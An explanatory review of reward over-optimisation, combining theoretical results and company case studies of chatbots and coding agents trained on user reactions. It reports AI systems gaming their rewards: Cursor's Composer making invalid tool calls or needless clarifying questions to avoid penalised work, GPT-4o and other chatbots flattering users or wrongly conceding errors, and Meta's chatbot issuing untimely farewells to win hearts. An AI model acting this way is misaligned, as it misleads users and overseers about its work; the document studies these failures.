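A reward can be accurate about everything it measures and still omit something that people care about. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model a robot whose reward covers only some of the attributes that matter to a person. They make these assumptions:

- The person is better off with more of any attribute, and the reward rises with every attribute it covers.
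- The attributes compete for limited resources, so beyond some point the robot can raise one only by lowering another.
- Pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than any level the person might name. (Formally, the set of feasible states above any given level of value is compact.)
- At least one omitted attribute can fall very low.
- The robot keeps going until the reward reaches its highest possible value, or rises without limit if it has none.

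They prove that the robot will then eventually push the person below any given level of well-being, if the omitted attribute can fall far enough. This is true of any incomplete reward and any optimisation method. Mixing several rewards, a correction discussed later, does not avoid the problem if the mixture still leaves out something that matters.

Their example is a recommender with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and community well-being. The true value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Designers reward only revenue and engagement quality, which are easier to measure. The table shows one possible path, assuming that no attribute can fall below zero.

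| Stage | Revenue and engagement quality, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Reward | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2.0 | 6.8 | 4.0 | 17.6 |
| Best point | 5.0 | 5.0 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| End | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first, a little more revenue or engagement quality is worth more than the diversity and well-being it displaces, so optimising the incomplete reward improves the overall outcome. It stops helping when the four attributes are equal. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that designers can keep making progress by changing the reward as different attributes become the most valuable to increase. This works only if the system does not waste resources and changes the world slowly enough for people to react.

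The theorem describes the end of the optimisation process and does not predict how soon the harm begins. Its assumption that attributes compete is also doubtful when the reward has been optimised only a little. A user who walks more may sleep better too, even if the reward ignores sleep. Competition is more plausible at the extremes, where a coach that counts only hours of exercise would have to take those hours from sleep.

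### Measuring over-optimisation

Researchers had often seen training go too far before anybody measured the effect carefully, because measuring it takes a very large number of human judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced human raters with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model, which labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on these labels, then optimised a language model against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

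They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model generates n responses and the system keeps the one with the highest proxy score. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself. To measure how far each method had moved from the original model, the team used d, the square root of the KL divergence. For best-of-n,

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

As d grew, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. These formulas fit the gain in gold score:

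Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

α reflects how quickly the early gains come, and β reflects how quickly over-optimisation erodes them. If α = 1 and β = 0.25, the best-of-n gain is d − 0.25d², which peaks at d = 2 and falls to zero at d = 4.

| Responses generated (n) | KL | d | True gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
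| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 16.0 | 4.00 | 0 |

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted what happened up to 60,000.

As the table shows, best-of-n leaves a wide margin for error in choosing n, because the KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of n. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) notes that best-of-n already behaves as if it had a KL penalty unless n grows exponentially. Reinforcement learning has no such built-in limit, since each update starts from the policy the last one produced. It also needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n to achieve the same improvement, so developers can't apply a safe KL limit for one method to the other.

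Larger proxy models gave higher gold scores and over-optimised less. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. The size of the language model mattered less than one might expect, as models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their peak gold scores at almost the same KL divergence.

At any given distance from the original model, the KL penalty raised the proxy score but not the gold score, so its effect was much like stopping training earlier. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on the training settings.

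"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" attributes the fall in the gold score mainly to extremal Goodhart, in which optimisation pushes the policy beyond the range of data where the learned reward is accurate. For example, if longer answers are always better in the training data, a reward model may learn to favour length, and the policy will then produce answers far longer than any in the data.

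The experiment measures how well a proxy stands in for the labels, but not whether the labels reflect what people need. If the gold model predicted compliance, its score could keep rising until the health coach recommended only the one-minute stretch to every user.

### How much optimisation the data can support

Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons helped, but they did not find a clean formula for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supply one. In their model, the true rewards of possible responses are independent and normally distributed, and the gain over the original policy is at most

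σ √(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}),

where σ is the standard deviation of the true rewards, K is the KL budget, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of responses that are relevant to a given prompt.

The formula combines a limit from the KL divergence with a limit from the data. A policy within a KL divergence of K can raise the average of a normally distributed reward by at most σ√(2K). M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt, and the policy can do no better than choose the best of these. The best of N independent normal draws is at most about σ√(2 ln N) above average.

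If p is 0.5, the data limit depends on ln(1 + M). A thousandfold increase in data, from 1,000 comparisons to a million, doubles this logarithm from 6.9 to 13.8, so it also doubles the KL budget worth using. The largest possible gain rises by only 41%.

Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, the square root of ln M explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gain, compared with 80.3% for the square root of M and 57.1% for M itself. But ln M alone explained 99.0%, so the evidence is stronger for sharply diminishing returns than for this exact formula. The pattern also held when noise changed about a third of the labels. The experiments still used a gold model instead of people and approximated reinforcement learning by reweighting sampled responses.

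The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) cites a result that the true reward inevitably rises and then falls under a broad class of methods that choose among responses after training, including best-of-n. This can't be true for every kind of error in the learned reward, because when the error is independent normal noise, a higher score is never a worse choice.

### When a KL penalty fails

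A KL penalty works by making it costly for the policy to produce responses that the original model rarely gave. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that this protection can fail completely if the errors in the reward are heavy-tailed. A quantity X is heavy-tailed if

e^(tx) × P(X > x) → ∞ as x grows, for every t > 0.

If the chance of an extreme error shrinks more slowly than any exponential as errors get larger, the policy can collect an enormous reward from a few very large errors while behaving almost exactly like the original model the rest of the time.

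For example, suppose the chance of an error larger than x is 1/x³. Errors above 10,000 then occur once in 10¹² responses. If the policy produces such responses once in 1,000 times, its average reward rises by at least 10, at a KL divergence of only about 0.02. If it instead produces errors above a million once in 100,000 times, its average reward again rises by at least 10, but the divergence is only about 0.0003. More extreme errors can therefore raise the average reward by at least as much with a smaller KL penalty, and the true value of the policy's responses need not improve.

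*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds that if a measure's error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the measure and the goal are negatively correlated among the highest scores. Choosing the option with the highest score is then worse than choosing one with a slightly lower score.

The result reverses when the error and the true value are independent and both light-tailed, and the true value has no upper limit. Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the penalty can then raise the true value as far as one likes.

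They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, by scoring tens of thousands of random or generated sequences and by searching for inputs with unusually high scores. One test on random text was ambiguous, but the other results were consistent with light tails. The highest-scoring input they found was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would have produced a KL divergence of about 13, and it would have raised the average reward by only about 0.02.

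If real reward models have light tails, the decline that Gao and colleagues observed needs another explanation. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the errors depend on the response's true value. A reward model might judge excellent and terrible responses correctly but make large errors on mediocre ones. The highest scores would then go to overrated mediocre responses, and searching harder would only find more of them.

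Developers can rule out heavy tails by limiting the reward, but this causes a problem if the real stakes are heavy-tailed. A trading system with a capped reward gets the same penalty for a ruinous loss as for a large one. A cap also doesn't fix a badly chosen signal. The health coach's reward was never more than 1 per suggestion, but it still favoured the wrong activity.

### Correlated proxies

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, propose a different penalty, based on how designers choose a proxy. Designers usually picture ordinary behaviour and pick a measure that tracks their goal when the system behaves that way. In a simulation of self-driving cars among human drivers, average speed was a reasonable proxy for short journeys. The optimised policy used its cars to block the on-ramps, which kept motorway traffic fast but left the drivers behind them stuck.

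Laidlaw and colleagues define a proxy as a measure that has a positive correlation r with the true reward under some base policy, such as ordinary driving. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy produces a lower true reward than the base policy earns. They prove that

true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)),

where both gains are in standard deviations under the base policy, and χ² (chi-squared) measures how far the new policy has moved from it. Suppose r is 0.8. A policy with a proxy gain of 0.9 and a χ² of 1 is certain to have a true gain of at least 0.375. If further training raises the proxy gain to 1.5 but χ² to 9, the lower limit falls to −0.375, so the policy may be worse than the one it replaced.

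They therefore recommend penalising χ² instead of KL divergence. KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio between new and old probabilities, while χ² averages the ratio itself and subtracts 1. If training raises a response's probability from 1 in 1,000 to 10%, that response adds 0.46 to the KL divergence and about 10 to χ². If the probability started at 1 in a million, the response adds 1.15 and about 10,000. In the heavy-tailed example above, the policies with KL divergences of 0.02 and 0.0003 have χ² values of about a million and a hundred million, so the χ² penalty grows as the errors become more extreme.

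They also recommend comparing the situations that a policy leads to with those the base policy leads to, as well as comparing their choices in each situation. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that gave slightly less insulin each time stayed close to the base policy's choices, but drove patients' glucose levels far outside the healthy range. Similarly, a coach that makes each month's suggestions slightly easier could leave its users very inactive. The two comparisons are equivalent for a chatbot trained on single replies, but not for one trained on whole conversations.

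The table gives the median true reward over five training runs (higher is better). The "KL penalty" is the usual penalty on choices, and the "χ² penalty" is one on situations and choices together.

| Task | Base policy | No penalty | KL penalty | χ² penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Glucose control (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
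| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |

Training without a penalty was harmful in every task. The χ² penalty helped most with glucose control, where the usual KL penalty did slightly worse than no training. For the chatbot, the difference between the penalties was smaller than the variation between runs with the KL penalty. In the pandemic task, a KL penalty on situations did best, at −10.24. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from comparing situations.

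These results make every penalty look somewhat better than it would in practice, because Laidlaw and colleagues report each one at the strength that gave the highest true reward. Developers of a real product can't observe the true reward, and the theoretical formula for the right strength requires them to know r.

### Why low error does not guarantee a good policy

Developers usually judge a reward model by its error on data kept out of training. Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) show in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* that a reward model can have a low error on such data and still produce a policy that does far worse than the best one available. They call this an error-regret mismatch, where regret is the gap in performance between the two policies. The mismatch arises mainly because optimisation changes which responses the policy gives.

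Suppose one of the coach's suggestions makes up 1 in 1,000 of the suggestions in the data. It is worth 0, but the reward model scores it at 10. Every other suggestion is worth 5, and the reward model scores them correctly. The average error is only 0.01, but a policy that maximises the score will always make the misjudged suggestion and earn 0 instead of 5.

Fluri and colleagues prove that a low enough average error does guarantee low regret. In this example, no suggestion is rarer than 1 in 1,000, so with an average error of 0.0001 the reward model couldn't misjudge any of them by more than 0.1. But they also prove that for any fixed average error, however small, there are realistic datasets that still allow high regret. The rarer a response is in the data, the less a large mistake about it affects the average. A chatbot can produce far more responses than any dataset could cover, so its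 developers can't rely on the average error being low enough.

Similar problems remain when developers add a penalty for moving away from the original policy. With a KL penalty of strength τ, the best policy multiplies each suggestion's original probability by exp(score/τ) and rescales the results to add up to 1. In the example, this has the following effects:

| Penalty strength τ | How often the coach makes the bad suggestion | Average true value |
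|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.2% | 4.94 |
| 1 | 13% | 4.35 |
| 0.5 | 96% | 0.22 |

When the penalty drops from 1 to 0.5, the coach goes from occasionally suggesting a mistake to suggesting almost nothing else. The test error is the same in every row, so the developers can't use it to choose between them.

### When to stop

The score that training maximises can't show when to stop, because it keeps rising after the true reward has peaked. Lambert, in the lecture *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation*, distinguishes this from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but badly on new ones. An over-optimised policy may really have improved at what the reward model measures, including on new prompts. (Version 12 of Meta's chatbot, discussed in the next section, is a case from a live product.)

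Developers therefore need a second measure that training does not use. Lambert describes how Anthropic split its preference data in half, trained a 52-billion-parameter reward model on each half, optimised a policy against one model and scored it with both. If the two scores diverge, the policy is probably exploiting errors specific to the first model. But both halves share whatever biases the raters had, so the scores can agree while the policy gets worse for users. To detect that, developers need a different kind of evidence, such as outcomes or considered judgements.

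When such evidence is scarce, it makes sense to stop early. In the best-of-n example, the gain peaks at 1 with 147 responses, but 25 responses already give a gain of 0.94. If the developers have underestimated over-optimisation, and β is 0.5 instead of 0.25, choosing the best of 25 responses still gives a gain of 0.37, while choosing the best of 147 gives none.

This reasoning assumes that optimisation helps at first, which is not true for every proxy. Training raises the coach's compliance reward by replacing walks with stretches, so the user's benefit falls from the start. The developers can't fix this by stopping sooner or adding a stronger penalty, and would have to reward something other than compliance.

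## What happened when companies trained products on user reactions

Researchers usually measure over-optimisation with simulated judges, because these let them see the true reward. Companies that train live products on user reactions can't see it, but OpenAI, Meta and the code editor company Cursor have published accounts of what they rewarded, what improved and what went wrong. The companies wrote most of these accounts themselves and chose which figures to release, so the accounts are better evidence of how such training can fail than of how often it does.

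### OpenAI's flattering update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing a new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this version flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The New York Times interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees about this period for *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025). The article mentions that when a user jokingly proposed a café that served soggy cereal, ChatGPT answered that the plan had potential.

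OpenAI trains its models on several rewards at once, which measure whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. For this update, it added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company still considers these clicks useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes the update weakened its primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

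OpenAI blamed a combination of changes. The same update also altered how the model used memory and fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial when the company tested it separately. To see how this can happen, suppose a candid reply scores 0.6 more than a flattering one, and three changes each shift the gap by 0.25 in favour of flattery. The candid reply still leads by 0.35 after any one change, but the flattering reply leads by 0.15 after all three.

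Other accounts emphasize different causes. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes an OpenAI model designer who said the update launched with a system message (standing instructions to the model) that had unintended effects. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that teams at OpenAI concluded they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. OpenAI's post reports no experiment that removed the changes one at a time, so outsiders can't tell how much of the flattery came from training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

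Users' choices had also shaped GPT-4o long before this update. The Wall Street Journal described a method known inside OpenAI as "local user preference optimization" in *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025; reposted by Low, 2025, as *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*). ChatGPT showed users two responses side by side, millions of times a day, and OpenAI trained the model on which ones they picked. Early versions trained heavily this way improved little on internal tests of science and reasoning, but did far better than expected on LM Arena, a public site where visitors choose between two models' answers. The finished model gave ChatGPT's daily user numbers what one person who worked on it called a "wow" bump. Some staff had warned that overusing these signals could make the model unsafe.

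### Why good test results did not stop the launch

Before a launch, OpenAI runs A/B tests, in which some users get the new version and the company compares their reactions with everyone else's. It tested several candidates for the April update this way, and a version known internally as HH performed best. Four employees told the New York Times that users preferred HH's responses and were more likely to come back daily.

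The A/B tests could not have done much to expose flattery. OpenAI says that in such tests it looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, among other things. It had trained the model on some of the same reactions, so a model that had learned to win approval would do well. The company's other evaluations also looked good, but none of those required for a launch measured sycophancy, even though OpenAI's published guidelines for its models discouraged it.

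After talking to HH, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone said the model felt off, and employees opened a Slack channel to discuss its sycophancy. OpenAI's managers chose to go with the favourable numbers over these impressions.

By Sunday 27 April, two days after completing the release, OpenAI could see that the model was not working as intended. It changed the system prompt that night, and on Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. The rollback restored a version from late March that was also somewhat sycophantic. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the March version was one of them. OpenAI kept it because an older version would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding.

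OpenAI then changed its launch rules so that behavioural problems such as deception, unreliability or an unsuitable personality can block a release even when the A/B results are good. It also promised to test for sycophancy before launches, give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes try models on volunteers first. In its first statement on the affair, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction.

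The rule about blocking launches most directly addresses what went wrong, since the testers had noticed the problem in time. But it works only if managers are willing to hold back a model that users like because a few colleagues have doubts. The promise about satisfaction is harder to assess, because someone may be satisfied for months with a chatbot that agrees with all their plans.

### Hearts at Meta

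Han and colleagues trained Meta's chatbot on heart reactions because hearts had a clear meaning, were numerous enough to learn from, and were linked with retention, as described earlier. Thumbs-down clicks were associated with lower retention, so the team had some evidence that reactions were related to whether people found the chatbot worth using. But this evidence was a correlation. Hearts also tended to come from particular kinds of conversation, such as bonding with the AI or personal writing, and people often used them to end a conversation warmly.

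The team trained a 70-billion-parameter model on three rewards. Two came from paid raters' comparisons, one for helpfulness and one for safety, and the third was the classifier that predicts hearts. In each round, the model generated four responses to a prompt, and training moved it towards the best one, subject to a KL penalty. Choosing the best of four is very mild optimisation, but the team repeated it for around 10,000 steps.

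Han and colleagues trained three versions with the same weights on helpfulness (0.7) and safety (0.3) but a different weight on hearts for each. They randomly assigned each user to one version, and each version received at least a million prompts.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on predicted hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in heart reactions from users | – | +9.7% | +28% |
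| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The safety score also fell, by a similar amount in both versions trained on hearts. The 28% gain has a 95% interval of roughly 19% to 37%, well above zero. The interval for the moderate version runs from under 1% to about 19%, so its true gain could be very small. Both intervals treat every prompt as independent, but the same person can send many prompts, so the real uncertainty is probably greater.

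The most obvious side effect was that the chatbot started saying goodbye at the wrong time. In one of the team's examples, a user greets the chatbot, and it replies that it was nice chatting and wishes them a wonderful day. In another, the user types gibberish several times and gets a farewell each time. Both versions trained on hearts also ended their responses with a follow-up question about half as often as the baseline.

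This happened because messages containing "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as the average message to receive a heart. People give hearts at the end of pleasant conversations, and the classifier could not distinguish hearts given for the farewell from hearts given because a pleasant conversation was ending. This is causal Goodhart, since saying goodbye sooner does not make the conversation more pleasant.

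Farewells can account for only a small part of the gain, though. About 0.1% of responses normally get a heart, so a 28% rise means about 280 more hearts per million responses. The aggressive version also produced about 21,000 more responses per million containing "bye". If those responses got hearts at twice the usual rate, they would add only about 2% to the total. Han and colleagues found that the main change was a more cheerful tone, with more exclamation marks and almost no change in length. The largest gains came in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

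It is much harder to say whether this change of tone was a fault. Some users surely enjoyed it. In one of the team's examples, a user says their day is going badly. The baseline response is a question about what is on their mind. The response with the higher predicted chance of a heart contains an offer to talk, reassurance that tough times are temporary, and a list of resources. People may well put a heart on the second response more often and still be better off with the first.

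The team limited the weight on hearts to deal with the problem, and judged that the moderate version struck a healthy balance. They saw no repeated goodbyes from that version, although its use of "bye" had nearly tripled. The existing scheme adds the rewards together, so a large enough gain in hearts can make up for a loss of helpfulness. For future work, they suggest rewarding predicted hearts only when a response also scores well on helpfulness. A chatbot could then earn a reward for saying goodbye when the user was leaving, but not for saying it in reply to a greeting.

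### Meta's character chatbots

*CharacterFlywheel* (March 2026) describes a longer effort at Meta to develop chatbots that play characters created by users of Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The project's stated goal was engagement. The team built 15 versions, starting in January 2024. It tested the first seven mostly inside the company, then released eight more after a public launch in July 2024.

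This team relied less on user reactions than Han and colleagues did. The main reward came from models fitted to trained raters' rankings of how engaging responses were. Separate classifiers predicted user behaviour, such as whether someone would give a thumbs-up or continue the conversation within ten minutes. The team used these two predictions to help choose examples for the model to imitate.

Meta judged each new version in a seven-day A/B test, using two measures:

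- Engagement breadth is the average share of periods in the week in which a user was active.
- Engagement depth is the average amount of activity among users who were active at all.

Depth, or average use per user, can rise because less active users leave. Suppose five users each send 10 messages a week and another five each send 2, so the average is 6. If the second group stops using the product, the average rises to 10 although nobody is using it more. Breadth falls in this case because there are fewer users, so the two measures are much more informative together than separately.

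Seven of the eight released versions improved on both breadth and depth. The largest gains were 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. The table shows version 12, the one that failed, alongside two of the most successful versions.

| Version | Change in breadth | Change in depth |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | +4.47% | +18.2% |
| 12 | +0.05% | −2.9% |
| 14 | +8.8% | +11.2% |

The gains came partly from images, not only from better conversation. Letting users ask for images raised breadth by 1.7%. The next version, in which the model could also add images without being asked, raised it by a further 2.1%, along with other improvements.

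Some of the other changes clearly helped users. Between versions 2 and 8, the rate at which characters broke their creators' instructions fell from 26.6% to 5.8%. Refusals of harmless requests from users also fell, from over 20% to under 5% by the last version. But by version 7, the model scored 50.5% on a standard set of difficult mathematics problems, compared with 68.0% for the general-purpose model it came from, though this may matter little for a chatbot that plays characters.

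### The failure of version 12

Before releasing a version, the team checked how often its reward models scored the new responses higher than the old ones. This win rate was usually between 50% and 65% on conversations from real users. For version 12, it was 70.7% on those conversations but 43.7% on conversations from inside the company, so the previous version usually scored higher there.

The team concluded that training had pushed the policy into a region where the reward model was unreliable. Gao and colleagues measured the same kind of over-optimisation in the laboratory, with a gold score in place of engagement. Version 12 also used far more emojis than most earlier versions, so the team changed its instructions to raters and its mix of training data. It now treats a large gap between the two win rates as a warning, and aims for a win rate of about 60% and at most 65%. (Another passage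 of the paper puts the limit at 70%.) Versions 13 to 15 kept to the stricter limit, and engagement rose again.

A ceiling like this is easy to apply, but it is based on a handful of releases at one company. A win rate also doesn't show why the reward model scores the new responses higher. A version could win 58% of comparisons just because it flattered people more. The gap between the two groups of conversations is more informative, since a real improvement should usually appear in both.

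*CharacterFlywheel* also explains why the team decided against using predicted user reactions as a direct reward in reinforcement learning. Users' habit of saving their thumbs-up for the final answer, and the differences between activities, were two of the reasons, as described earlier. The other two concern the conversation around a response:

- People tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where pleasantries such as "have a good night" are common. A model trained on these reactions learns to be ingratiating, and the paper compares this with OpenAI's trouble with ChatGPT.
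- The classifiers paid too much attention to how satisfied the user had seemed in earlier turns, and too little to the response they were supposed to judge.

If a user has been delighted for ten messages and then receives a mediocre reply, a classifier with the second fault will score that reply highly, and training will reinforce it. The team therefore used predicted reactions only to help rank candidate responses, from which it picked training examples. This limits the damage because the model imitates existing responses and has less opportunity to find new ones that exploit the classifier. The paper leaves open whether reinforcement learning could use such signals safely.

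Fixing the reward model does not always fix the behaviour. The team removed all emojis from the text that the reward model saw, so that it could neither favour nor penalise them. The average number of emojis per response still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. The team attributes this to models' tendency to copy the style of earlier turns in the conversations used as prompts. The team now cleans the prompts too.

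Meta recognised version 12 as a failure because engagement fell. If a version had raised engagement by making lonely users more dependent on their characters, it would have passed these tests.

### Cursor's coding tools

Programmers give a different kind of feedback, because they have to use what they are given. Cursor first trained on user reactions with Tab, a tool that suggests a programmer's next edit. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe a simplified version of the reward: 0.75 for a suggestion that the user accepts, −0.25 for one they reject, and 0 if Tab suggests nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, a suggestion has an average reward of

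0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25,

so Tab should speak up only when p is above 25%. The real reward also took account of the size of a suggestion and possible edits elsewhere in the code.

The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Multiplying 0.79 by 1.28 gives 1.01, so programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before for the same amount of work. They were interrupted less often, but a reward that only counted acceptances would not have measured that benefit.

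In March 2026, Cursor described a similar method for Composer, an agent that edits code and runs commands. According to *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, the company collects billions of tokens (small pieces of text) from users' sessions, converts users' responses into rewards and updates the model. It then tests the new version and releases it if nothing has become significantly worse. The cycle takes about five hours, so the training data come from nearly the same model that the company is training, which makes over-optimisation less likely.

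Cursor reported that in A/B tests of Composer 1.5, the model's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and response times fell by 10.3%. An edit that stays is better evidence of good code than one a programmer merely accepted, because the programmer has had time to run it. But an edit can also stay because nobody has looked at it again.

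Training also produced two kinds of reward hacking. Composer has to call tools to read files or run commands, and Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid call. In one case, Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. Genuine attempts at those tasks often received a negative reward, which made them less likely in future. Invalid calls received no reward or penalty, so they gradually replaced genuine attempts. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

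In the other hack, Composer asked users to clarify their requests to avoid the risk of making a bad edit, since part of the reward depended on the edits it made. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but the reward never made asking another question worse than making a risky edit. Cursor noticed through monitoring that Composer was making fewer edits and changed the reward to stop the decline.

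In both hacks, Composer earned a reward of zero by not doing the work. Tab's designers had given silence a reward of zero on purpose, because an unwanted suggestion is worse than none. Composer's zero was an oversight, because a broken call does not help someone who has asked for working code. Training on hearts made Meta's chatbot ask too few questions, while training on edits made Composer ask too many, and neither reward measured whether a question was worth asking.

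Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes cheating harder to get away with, because real users complain when a tool fails, so each hack produces a bug report. This is convincing for broken tool calls, which users notice at once, but less convincing for a security flaw that nobody discovers for a year. User complaints also did not protect OpenAI, whose test users liked the flattering model.

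### Later decisions and a mental-health chatbot

OpenAI kept training on user reactions after the rollback. GPT-5, released in August 2025, was less agreeable than GPT-4o. Many users found it cold, and Altman restored the older model for paying subscribers. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October the head of ChatGPT told staff that the new, safer version was not connecting with users, and shared goals that included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. In December, Altman wrote in a memo that ChatGPT should improve through "better use of user signals". Schechner and colleagues add that OpenAI says it has adjusted its training to stop such signals from becoming too powerful, and balances them with expert review and extensive testing.

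These events show why a fix may not last. Users' reactions had rewarded the flattery, and many of the same users objected when the company reduced it. Their objections deserve some weight, since people can have good reasons to value a warm tone, but a company that tracks daily use will feel pressure to give in whether or not the objections are justified.

More recently, Zhu, Smyth and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, describe how Slingshot AI improved the system prompt of Ash, its chatbot for mental-health support, without changing the model. In each of eight cycles, AI agents analysed recent conversations and proposed up to three new prompts, which clinicians reviewed. The company then tested the prompts on users for about 48 hours. It excluded any that did worse on tests of safety or sycophancy, and adopted whichever of the rest most improved next-day retention, the share of users who come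 back the following day. In one cycle, no new prompt beat the current one, so the company kept it.

The measured gains add up to a 29.4% improvement in retention. Zhu and colleagues point out that this is too high, because picking the best result in each cycle favours results inflated by luck, an effect known as regressional Goodhart. Their correction shrinks each gain towards the average and reduces the total to 13.2%. Across the seven successful cycles, each new prompt improved retention by just under 2% on average, compared with just under 4% before the correction. Only two of the cycles were convincing individually.

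The team gives three reasons for choosing retention over a clinical measure such as a depression questionnaire. Retention needs no survey, whereas questionnaires are a burden and many people stop filling them in. People who use Ash more also tend to show greater improvement in depression scores. And the company can't study long-term effects unless enough users return. These are reasonable arguments for recording retention, but weaker ones for optimising it. People may keep using Ash because they are getting better, in which case a prompt that brings more people back would not necessarily help them recover. Checking each prompt for safety and sycophancy first is an improvement on OpenAI's process in April 2025, though it can only catch the problems those checks cover.

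### What the companies measured

None of the companies reported a direct measure of long-term benefit to users. The table lists what they used instead.

| Product | Main feedback behind the change | How the company judged the result | What could raise the result without helping |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Thumbs and side-by-side choices, among other rewards | User preference and daily return | Flattery |
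| Meta's chatbot | Heart reactions, with raters' judgements | Rate of heart reactions | Cheerful farewells |
| Meta's characters | Raters' rankings, with some user reactions | Breadth and depth of engagement | Habit or dependence |
| Composer | Users' responses, including to edits | Surviving edits, complaints and speed | Faults that nobody has noticed |
| Ash | Next-day retention | Next-day retention | Reasons to return that have nothing to do with recovery |

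Of these signals, whether Composer's edits survive probably tracks benefit to the user most closely, because working code is usually what the programmer wanted and bad code is often easy to notice. Someone who asks a chatbot whether to leave their job may never learn if the advice was good, or may learn a year later, when no log connects the result with the advice.

In the first four cases, people discovered the problem by looking at something that training had not rewarded. OpenAI's testers talked to the model, and Han and colleagues read conversations and counted goodbyes. The team behind the characters compared two groups of conversations, and Cursor tracked how often Composer made edits. Most of these checks took little effort. OpenAI had its warning before the launch but had no rule that required it to act on the warning.

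Return visits, the measure that companies most often treat as a sign of real value, appear in three of the five cases. A spokesperson for OpenAI told the New York Times that return visits show ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. But OpenAI also reported, from research with MIT that included a month-long study of 981 people, that extended daily use was associated with worse outcomes for users. This is a correlation, and people who are already lonely or unwell may use chatbots more. Either way, a company can't tell from a rise in daily use whether its users are doing better or worse.

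## Approval won by flattery, deception or targeting

The companies in the last section mostly judged their products by whether users approved of them or came back. A system can earn approval by serving people better, but also by agreeing with what they already believe, hiding its failures from them, or giving bad advice only to the few users who will approve of it. The evidence for flattery comes from chatbots on the market, the evidence for deception includes experiments with human evaluators, and the main evidence for targeting comes from simulated users.

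### Early studies of flattery

Sharma, Tong and colleagues tested five chatbots then in use from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023). The chatbots praised a poem or an argument more when the user claimed to have written it. When a user replied to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", they often backed down, and Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. If the user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%. The chatbots also went along with users who credited a famous poem to the wrong poet, even though they could name the right poet when asked directly.

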